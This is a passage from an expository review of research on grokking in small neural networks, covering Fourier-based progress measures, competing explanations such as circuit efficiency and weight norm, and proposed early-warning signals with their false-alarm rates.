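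Weight decay appears to drive both later phases, because the Fourier circuit reaches the same training loss as memorisation with smaller weights. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss never rose. However, Power and colleagues' division example grokked without weight decay, given a million steps. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities in training, known as slingshots, can have a similar effect to weight decay.

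Grokking also requires the right amount of data. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. At a modulus of 53, networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but grokked with a weight decay of 5. At a modulus of 401, 30% of the pairs was enough data for networks to generalise without delay under any weight decay.

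The method has also worked on group composition, a broader class of problem that includes modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adapted restricted and excluded loss to this class and found the same three phases. Grokking again happened during cleanup, after restricted loss had begun to fall.

### How much depended on hindsight

In their abstract, Nanda and colleagues describe measures that "precede the grokking phase transition". Excluded loss does start to rise around epoch 1,400, some 8,000 epochs before test loss drops. But nobody could have plotted that rise at epoch 5,000, because calculating excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which come from a Fourier transform of the neuron-logit map at the end of training. Guessing them earlier would have meant choosing among about 3.8 million sets of five frequencies out of 56. The key frequencies from another run wouldn't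 have helped much, because they differ between seeds. One other seed ended with 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another with 40, 44 and 53.

The choice to look at Fourier components also came from studying networks that had finished training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that Fourier-based theories of grokking assume a connection between the Fourier basis and modular addition. Fourier features can represent the task, but that doesn't mean training must produce them. The paper instead tries to derive their appearance from the statistics of the training data.

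This second kind of hindsight isn't a problem when researchers train more networks on the same task. Having reverse engineered one network, they can look for Fourier components from the first step of every later run on modular addition. But if no network has yet shown an ability, there is nothing to reverse engineer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that if researchers can fully understand small models, they might use what they learn to design measures for larger ones.

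A forecast would also need a threshold. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues have a known one, but nobody knows how high excluded loss has to rise before test loss falls. Nanda and colleagues drew the boundaries between the phases only after seeing the complete curves.

All five seeds finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times. A first test would have been to check whether the level of excluded loss at the transition in some of these runs predicted the transition in the others, but the paper doesn't attempt this.

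### Measures that don't need the finished network

The measures differ in how much they require a researcher to know in advance.

| Measure | Requires the final key frequencies | Requires the Fourier basis | Main change in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | yes | yes | circuit formation and cleanup |
| Excluded loss | yes | yes | circuit formation |
| Largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies | no | yes | similar to excluded loss |
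| Gini coefficient | no | yes | cleanup |
| Sum of squared weights | no | no | circuit formation and cleanup |

The third measure comes from a footnote in which Nanda and colleagues suggest removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn, computing the training loss each time, and taking the largest value. They left out the plots, saying only that the results look broadly similar. If so, a researcher who already knew about the Fourier algorithm could have watched the circuit form thousands of epochs before the jump, though without knowing when the jump would come. This measure also works for runs that never grok, which have no final key frequencies.

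Another option is to guess the key frequencies early. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks frequencies by their strength in the first layer of weights, without using data, and confirms that grokked networks rely on a few of them. This ranking can be computed at any checkpoint, but early in training all the frequencies have roughly similar strength.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, investigated whether those small initial differences affect which frequencies survive training. They trained many networks from the same starting embedding, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training data. A frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived to the end of training. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived almost every time. But the same embedding could still lead to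 different final frequencies, so this method gives a probability for each frequency rather than a definite list.

Ding and colleagues also separated the frequencies that survived from those that didn't with 83.8% accuracy, using each frequency's initial strength and its rate of change at step 4. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because only three to five frequencies usually survive. With a modulus of 59, which the paper uses in some experiments, there are 29 candidates, so predicting that none will survive would be right 83–90% of the time.

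He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived why a head start matters, for two-layer networks with very small starting weights. In each hidden unit, every frequency has a strength α in the input weights, a strength β in the output weights, and a mismatch D between the phases of the two. With modulus p, early training approximately follows

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D

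dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

Growth speeds up as α and β increase, much as in the equation dv/dt = v² for linear self-attention. A frequency that starts slightly stronger, or with a smaller mismatch, soon dominates its unit. However, the derivation assumes that the network trains on the complete table, which rules out grokking. In a network with 512 hidden units and a modulus of 23, different units also settled on different frequencies and together used all 11, so there was no short list of key frequencies to predict.

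Measures of sparsity avoid the problem because they show that a few frequencies dominate without specifying which ones. Besides the Gini coefficient, researchers use the inverse participation ratio. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the frequency strengths, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1/n when n frequencies are equally strong and 1 when there is only one. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) used this ratio to compare networks that grok modular addition with networks that learn it steadily, and concluded that both learn the same Fourier features. So a rising ratio is a sign that the network is learning the algorithm, but not necessarily that a sudden jump will follow.

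Sparsity also gives less warning, because in the runs of Nanda and colleagues the Gini coefficient rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. A single threshold would not work for every training method either. In the additional networks that generalised with weight decay, the Gini coefficient of the embedding ended between 0.55 and 0.80. In three networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units (here half at a time), it ended between 0.20 and 0.26, even though their test accuracy was above 99.95%.

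Measuring the size of the weights requires no knowledge of the task, but the size changes differently across experiments. It fell during circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' main run, but was still growing while test loss dropped sharply in He and colleagues' grokking experiment. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found that it stayed within about 4% of its starting level throughout the plateau in 30 runs on another task. A researcher who didn't already know how a particular setup behaves couldn't tell whether to watch for a rise or a fall. Other general-purpose measures, such as those in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), work on many tasks but lack a direct link to a known algorithm.

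Restricted loss can fail on closely related problems. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), keeping only the key frequencies left a loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for modular addition but 0.71 for modular subtraction. The subtraction network also depended on several frequencies that did not meet the criterion for key frequencies.

Lin and Wang tested most directly whether these measures would give useful warning without hindsight. Their networks had to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard, so Lin and Wang knew before training began which component of the output to keep or remove. In four runs, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Excluded loss kept falling and rose only around the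 time of the jump. Fifty epochs is little notice, since the plateau lasted more than 8,000 epochs in an example run on this task.

Lin and Wang found a much earlier change by briefly raising or lowering the weight decay at different points on the plateau. Starting about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, larger changes in weight decay shifted the time of grokking by consistently larger amounts. But they had to train every altered copy until it grokked to measure those shifts, so the result was not available as a warning during the original run.

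## Has the explanation of grokking predicted anything new?

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a grokked network adds by studying training runs that had already finished. An explanation is more convincing if it also predicts behaviour nobody has seen. The Fourier algorithm they found doesn't by itself explain why a network would replace memorised answers that already give perfect training accuracy, or how long the replacement should take. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some with testable consequences.

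### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) considers two kinds of circuit that get the training examples right, one that memorises the answers and one that computes them. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the right answers' logits, which normally requires larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so training favours the more efficient circuit.

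Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, and then training gradually shifts weight to the generalising one. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell without delay.

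Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A generalising circuit already gets a new training example right, whereas a memorising circuit has to store one more answer. Let P_gen be the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) that the generalising circuit needs to reach a given logit, and P_mem(D) the norm that the memorising circuit needs with D training examples. P_mem(D) rises with D and P_gen doesn't, so they should cross at a critical dataset size:

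P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

With fewer than D_crit training examples, memorising is more efficient and the network shouldn't grok. Weight decay strength doesn't appear in the equation, so changing it should affect how long grokking takes but not D_crit.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer than D_crit of the same examples, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. The network should then return to memorising and lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It differs from ordinary forgetting, which usually happens when a network trains on new material.

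With about D_crit examples, neither circuit has a clear advantage. The network might then end up with a mixture of the two and middling test accuracy, an outcome called semi-grokking. It might also settle on a single circuit, so under the theory semi-grokking is possible but not certain.

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. They also trained networks on large datasets and checked that the Fourier algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit. Results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some generalising ones.

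For ungrokking, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on only a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. Final test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero as subset size decreased, and the curves of accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different weight decays.

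Semi-grokking was harder to find. Of 200 runs (ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs), at least 6 clearly ended with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%.

Ungrokking is the better evidence, because it follows from the theory, as does the prediction that weight decay shouldn't matter. But the theory predicts only which circuit eventually dominates, not when this happens or the value of D_crit. The experiments suggest that there may be no single value. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that D_crit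 is oversimplified, and they don't explain why grokking takes so much longer as the dataset shrinks.

Their work did produce a measure that needs less hindsight than excluded loss. They split the logits into a Fourier part, summed over all 56 frequencies, and a remainder that they attribute to memorisation. In one randomly chosen run, by step 1,500 the Fourier part contributed more to the right answer's logit than the remainder did, and test loss began to fall at step 3,500. The point where the Fourier part overtakes the remainder would be a natural threshold for warning of that fall. But this is only one run, and the split tends to count some memorisation as part of the Fourier algorithm.

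### The size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay through the weight norm alone, without reference to circuits. They held the norm at a series of values and minimised the training loss at each. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest in a middle range and rose on both sides. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data quickly, then has to wait for weight decay to shrink its weights into the middle range. If weight decay γ shrinks the norm exponentially from w₀, it reaches the critical norm w_c after a time

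t ≈ (1/γ) · ln(w₀/w_c)

If the explanation of grokking is right, halving the weight decay should double the delay before a model generalizes. In transformers learning modular addition, this relation held over a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay values, though some seeds consistently took longer than others.

The account also implies that researchers can induce grokking where it doesn't normally occur by starting with overly large weights. Liu and colleagues did this on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training examples instead of 60,000. A network classifying film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000, though less abruptly than in modular addition. Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated grokking in modular addition by starting with smaller weights and holding their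 norm constant.

If grokking required the critical norm, a network held above it would never generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this. They first trained small networks on addition modulo 59 without interference. The norm at the moment of grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share varied from 30% to 65%, which looks like a threshold. In further runs, they waited until the network had memorised its training data and then rescaled all its weights after every step, so that the norm stayed at ρ times the critical value. Networks grokked at every norm tested for this modulus, and the time they took followed

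T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

The table compares the measured medians, at a learning rate of 0.001, with this formula when scaled to match at ρ = 1.

| Held norm (ρ) | Measured steps to grokking | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 1,320 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,600 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 38,700 |

Raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical value roughly doubles the wait before grokking. Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded from runs of up to 20,000 steps that the networks at ρ = 1.30 would never grok, but the networks grokked when given more time.

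A finer sweep showed that the formula holds up to ρ = 1.25, beyond which the delay grows more slowly. Four moduli from 41 to 71 had nearly the same α, but at modulus 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 didn't grok within the time allowed. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely altered the grokking time by at most about 15%.

The law is less general than these fits suggest. In a one-layer attention network, α was about 15, and the law applied only after Truong and colleagues removed layer normalisation, which rescales activity between layers in most transformers. With normalisation, no single norm controlled the timing. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as using less weight decay.

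These experiments contradict the idea that grokking requires one particular norm, but confirm that the norm can cause the delay. They don't provide a forecast, because a researcher has to let a network grok to find the critical norm and fit the constant in front of the exponential separately for each modulus.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that weight decay matters because it spreads the embeddings evenly, and that this leads to grokking only if the training pairs cover the table well enough. They propose tracking the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, but they report that this changes almost exactly in step with test loss, so it would give no warning. The distance also depends on which frequencies a network uses. On a circle of radius 1 with modulus 113, consecutive numbers are 0.11 apart at frequency 2 and 1.98 apart at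 frequency 52, so no single threshold would suit both. Both frequencies appeared in the runs of Nanda and colleagues.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks don't always learn modular addition in the way that Nanda and colleagues described. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call that algorithm the clock, because it adds angles around a circle. They found that a transformer with constant attention, which can't use attention to multiply, learns another method. It averages the two embeddings, which gives a point inside the circle:

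½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this point from the centre gives the sum, up to a possible reversal. Every pair with the same sum lies on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right slice of the "pizza". It can do that with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP layer. The resulting score for each answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

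The second factor is the clock's score. The first is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and the network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in such a network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. They then varied how much of the attention pattern a transformer could use. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

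The pizza algorithm doesn't undermine the efficiency account, which requires only that some generalising circuit exists. Restricted loss should also still work on networks that use the pizza algorithm. For a fixed sum, the extra factor in its score averages about 0.64, so keeping only the waves in a + b leaves a weaker copy of the clock's score, which still peaks at the right answer.

Other networks are harder to explain this way. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. But the test for circularity was strict, and a network whose main components each mix two frequencies would fail it even though Fourier measures could still describe it. However, Zhong and colleagues also found embeddings that lay along a line, and restricted loss may not track the right computation in those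 networks.

The two algorithms may also be versions of a single, more abstract method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate forms of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In a pizza network with modulus 59, a unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds to numbers about 4 away, because 59/15 is 3.93. Each group of units narrows the answer to regularly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is a candidate for every group.

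### The dispute over group operations

The mechanism is more contested for the group S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must predict the result of combining them. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposes an algorithm based on representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying matrices. Irreducible representations, the basic ones that all others are built from, play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. The network supposedly looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The score is highest when c is correct.

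Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found units that sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put a given object in a given position. Knowing which object is in each position is enough to identify the rearrangement. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which only distinguishes even from odd rearrangements.

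Their account also makes a prediction that the other doesn't. Each unit signals membership of a coset with an input of zero, but ReLU also turns negative inputs into zeros, which blurs the signal. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value after training should therefore help. Stander and colleagues did this in 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Both mechanisms fit much of the same evidence, because counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the same traces. The dispute therefore affects the explanation but not restricted or excluded loss, which depend on the pattern in the outputs rather than on how the network produces it. Still, two groups studied the same small network and disagreed about what it computes, which is a reason for caution about reverse engineering.

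### Calculating the solution before training

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated in advance what a network needs to learn. For S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, they used the multiplication table alone to identify two sets of 16 dimensions in the 120-dimensional input, either of which is sufficient. In 20 ordinary runs, networks fitted their training data by step 400 but took a median of 64,050 steps to grok. When networks were confined to one of these sets from the start, the median fell to 150. Networks confined to 16 random dimensions couldn't fit the training data.

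They also calculated the highest accuracy a network could reach without the necessary information. If it can only tell even rearrangements from odd ones, 60 answers remain equally likely for every pair, so its accuracy can't exceed 1/60. Across 157 configurations that withheld information in this way, final accuracy was within 3% of the calculated maximum on average. This result is less informative about grokking than it looks, because no network could recover information missing from its input, whatever causes the delay.

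The test of timing is more relevant. Jeong and colleagues rotated the starting embeddings towards the target dimensions by different amounts, fitted a curve to the grokking times of 65 such runs, and extended it to ordinary starting weights. The curve gave 63,158 steps, within 1.4% of the actual median. But individual runs took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, even though they all began with about the same share of their embeddings in the target dimensions, so the curve can't be used to predict which runs will grok sooner.

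That share, the alignment, is also a candidate progress measure. Rotating the embeddings towards the target at step 5,000 made networks grok 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equal rotation in a random direction, so alignment meets the causal condition. Again, alignment has no obvious threshold. Its median was 0.55 around the time of grokking and 0.91 at the end, but eight of the 20 runs generalised despite finishing between 0.33 and 0.57.

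The S₅ runs also show a problem with measures that add up all the structured parts of the output, as Varma and colleagues do with frequencies. At step 10,000, 96% of the structured part only distinguished even permutations from odd ones, which isn't enough to solve the task. The problem doesn't arise in Varma and colleagues' experiments because, with a prime modulus, any single frequency identifies the right answer.

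### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency explanation depends on weight decay, yet Power and colleagues had already seen networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may mildly favour efficient circuits. Truong and colleagues cite reports of networks that grokked on images and text without weight decay, even as their weight norm increased.

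*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) explains why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1, so a wrong answer drops out of the probability calculation when its logit is about 17 below the right one's. Eventually the computed loss is zero and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues changed the probability formula to avoid these rounding errors, and networks then grokked without weight decay or other regularisation.

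This result contradicts the claim that grokking requires weight decay, though weight decay may still speed it up through the mechanism Varma and colleagues describe. The result doesn't affect the Fourier measures, which don't rely on any assumption about what drives the change.

### A late collapse

Generalisation can also disappear with no change to the training data. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for about ten million steps. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, and much later it collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. A measure based on the distribution of singular values in the weight matrices detected the collapse, but the other progress measures they compared, including the weight norm, did not.

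The collapse shows that those measures aren't reliable guides to a whole training run. The efficiency account doesn't predict it either, since it predicts a return to memorisation only when the dataset shrinks. The collapse doesn't test restricted and excluded loss, because images of digits have no key frequencies to keep or remove. But modular addition may have a similar problem. In the semi-grokking run with 1,532 pairs, test loss rose again at around 32 million epochs, long after the network had generalised, and Varma and colleagues say they don't know why.

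## Can the onset of grokking be forecast while training runs?

Restricted and excluded loss depend on knowing how a network does modular addition. Researchers have also looked for warning signs that they can compute from the loss curve, the gradients or the network's internal activity without reverse engineering the task. Several of these signs appear before grokking, but it is much less clear how often they also appear in runs that never grok.

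### Signs in the loss and its gradients

Notsawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens*, reported that certain oscillations in the loss during the first few epochs mean the network will probably grok if trained for much longer. They detected these oscillations by applying a Fourier transform to the learning curve and measuring the strength of its low-frequency part. They wanted a way to find training settings that lead to grokking that takes little compute, so the method is meant to predict whether a network will grok, not when.

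Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses gradients instead. From the current parameters, Xu takes one step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B, goes back, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. If the gradients were the same everywhere, both orders would end at the same point. The commutator defect measures how far apart they end:

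D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two endpoints, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point. The alarm fires when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

Xu reports that in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. Across 43 runs with widely varying learning rates, the lead time grew as the time to grokking raised to the power 1.27. Xu then tested SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck, in which it reads a string of parentheses and gives the nesting depth at each position. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and in 11 of them the defect rose first, by 800 to 112,000 steps. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, with lead times from 200 to 65,000 steps. The exponent relating lead time to grokking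 time was 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck.

Xu considers an exponent above 1 useful because the warning then takes up a larger share of the run when grokking is slow. But an alarm unrelated to grokking would produce the same pattern. Suppose an alarm always fires at step 1,000, and three runs grok at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000, giving lead times of 1,000, 9,000 and 99,000 steps. A power law fits these lead times with an exponent of 1.17 and an R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) of 0.99, nearly the same as the 1.18 and 0.99 from Xu's SCAN runs.

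The alarm time in Xu's runs varied somewhat, but runs with the same alarm time often grokked at very different steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm fired at step 200 in all three Dyck runs, which grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two SCAN runs with a learning rate of 0.0005, it fired at step 1,500, and the runs grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. The fitted formula also fails when grokking is slow. For the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training started.

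The defect, D, may partly reflect the end of memorisation. Its numerator is roughly proportional to the curvature times the size of one gradient, while its denominator is the product of two gradient sizes. D can therefore rise just because the gradients shrink, as they do once a network has fitted its training data.

Some causal evidence links the defect to grokking. When Xu injected noise that raises the defect, SCAN networks grokked after about 8,500 steps instead of 9,500 to 17,500. A single push along the direction of the defect made Dyck networks grok at about step 1,500 instead of 2,900. Such perturbations had no effect in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, though a restricted gradient could slow learning for other reasons too.

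### Signs in the network's representations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a separate paper from the one on held weight norms, measure how evenly a network's activity spreads over different directions. They record the activity just before the output layer on 512 training examples, and calculate the share pₖ of the variance along each of its d principal directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

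H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log d

H equals 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when all of it lies in a single direction. In ten one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, H started at about 0.78 and averaged 0.609 when grokking occurred, after an average of 14,360 steps.

The fall in entropy seems to reflect the formation of the Fourier circuit. In five further runs, entropy had a correlation of −0.82 with a measure of how closely the main directions of activity match sine and cosine waves. Some evidence also suggests that the fall in entropy helps cause grokking. Mixing a little of one example's activity into another's, which keeps entropy high, delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps.

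The paper gives two very different warning times. A sharp drop in entropy, of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, came an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. The other figure is 12,370 steps, and it comes from a formula for the time remaining:

ΔT ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

When H is 0.70, for example, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps until grokking. The formula explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time, and a forecast for a single run has a 95% margin of about 6,000 steps either way. The 12,370 steps are the average time between the first forecast that was within 20% of the correct value and grokking. Nobody could have known at the time that the forecast was right, and a forecast that drifts during training may be close by chance. The paper also gives an average error of 4.1%, but Truong and colleagues measured it one step before grokking, when predicting immediate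 grokking would have been more accurate.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well the same layer separates the possible answers. Its metric, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), is the average squared distance between the centres of different answer classes divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. An alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, it fired an average of 950 steps (range 500 to 1,300) before test accuracy passed 95%. In all eight runs, an alarm based on the weight norm fired only after grokking.

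ILDR requires labelled test examples, so anyone who can compute it can also watch test accuracy. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was between 31% and 37% in three runs, 99% in one and 7% in the other. Guessing would give about 1%, so the rise in accuracy was already visible in most of these runs. Test loss might have given a similarly early warning, but Golwala compares ILDR only with the weight norm and a gradient signal.

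Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures Reveal Grokking Is an Emergent Phase Transition*, separated the information that neurons carry only as a group (synergy) from the information they duplicate (redundancy). They found distinct phases in these quantities before grokking. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, adapted the reduced density matrix from quantum chemistry, where it describes pairs of electrons without the full state of a molecule. Their version describes pairs of data points, and they tracked its eigenvalues during training as a general signal of phase transitions.

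*Two Speeds of Learning* gives a reason to expect signs like these well before the jump. In modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, it found that the layers before the final one improved gradually while the final layer stayed biased toward the training examples. Forecasting the jump from this gradual improvement would still require a threshold. The paper also concludes that the delayed generalisation Liu and colleagues produced on handwritten digits is spurious, because their unusual training setup first made the representations worse. A forecasting method that works on those networks might therefore not work on modular addition.

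### False alarms

On the Dyck task with a learning rate of 0.001, a timer set to step 200 would have matched Xu's alarm in every run. To show that an alarm is better than a timer, researchers have to test the alarm on runs that never grok.

Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked. The alarm may well have fired in them, since Xu notes that in modular arithmetic the curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that didn't grok, and the alarm requires only a tenfold rise in the defect. ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown because every network in Golwala's experiments grokked unless Golwala interfered with its training. Truong and colleagues describe one clear false alarm. When they trained an MLP on addition modulo 41, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero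 for all 80,000 steps.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report a false-alarm rate as well as the lead time in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They track the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. In each 500-step window, they fit a linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities (on a log scale) changes, and calculate the rule's error in reproducing the measurements, called the residual. The residual tends to rise when the network is reorganising its outputs, and an alarm fires when it exceeds some multiple of its baseline in the same run.

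The method was tested on 17 two-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. Five grokked within the 6,000-step limit and 12 did not. The table shows three versions of the alarm, with exact 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in time | False alarms | 95% interval | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 × baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 62–100% | 1,774 steps |
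| Above 10 × baseline in two windows running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 21–79% | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 × baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 5–57% | not reported |

Wang and colleagues chose the middle rule, which gave ten alarms that did not come too late. Four of those ten runs (40%) went on to grok, compared with 29% of all 17 runs, so an alarm should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of grokking only slightly.

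The intervals are wide because 12 runs are so few. Six false alarms in 12 runs are compatible with any true rate between 21% and 79%. At 21%, there would still be a 2.5% chance of six or more false alarms, and at 79%, a 2.5% chance of six or fewer. Even zero false alarms would rule out only rates above about 22%, since at that rate there is still a 5% chance of no false alarms in 12 runs (0.78¹²). Showing that the rate is below the 5% that Howe allows would take 59 negative runs with no false alarms.

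It's also doubtful whether all 12 runs are true negatives. Wang and colleagues found that some networks without weight decay took more than 500,000 steps to generalise, so a run that stops at 6,000 steps may be too short. In their experiments, almost all the networks that grokked in time had a weight decay of at least 1, so anyone who knew that setting could have separated the two groups fairly well before training began.

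The paper also compares the residual with the weight norm, which was better at distinguishing which runs would grok but worse at locating the jump in time. Using the highest value in each run, the norm ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one 98% of the time. The residual did so 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues also set a threshold for each measure, using other runs to give both the same false-alarm rate. In the test runs, the residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead time of 274 steps, while the norm gave no alarms.

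### Thresholds set on a handful of runs

A threshold chosen on a few runs can fail on new ones even if the task stays the same. Suppose a researcher has five grokking runs and sets the threshold just below their lowest peak, so that the alarm catches all five. A sixth run with the same settings has a one-in-six chance of having the lowest peak of all, in which case the alarm would probably miss it. Fitting several constants, such as a threshold, a window length and a baseline, makes such failures more likely.

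Wang and colleagues did not tune their threshold on either set of seeds, but its performance depended heavily on the seed. The rule caught four of the five runs that grokked in the first set. In a second set of 16 runs, with the same task and type of network, five grokked and the rule never fired.

Truong and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.609, the average entropy H at grokking, so a network can grok before reaching it. In their five additional runs, H at grokking was 0.607, 0.617, 0.555, 0.654 and 0.621, so an alarm at the threshold would have come too late in three of them. The forecast also depends strongly on the exact threshold. At H = 0.70, the formula gives 4,700 steps with the average threshold, 7,000 with the lowest value from the ten main runs and 1,500 with the highest.

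Different tasks have different thresholds too. The average entropy at grokking was 0.589 for multiplication and 0.655 for the permutation group S₅. In S₅, the sharp drop in entropy came before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the other five to networks grokking too quickly for their 1,000-step detection window. They suggest using a short pilot run to find the threshold for a new task, but the pilot can't provide one until it has grokked.

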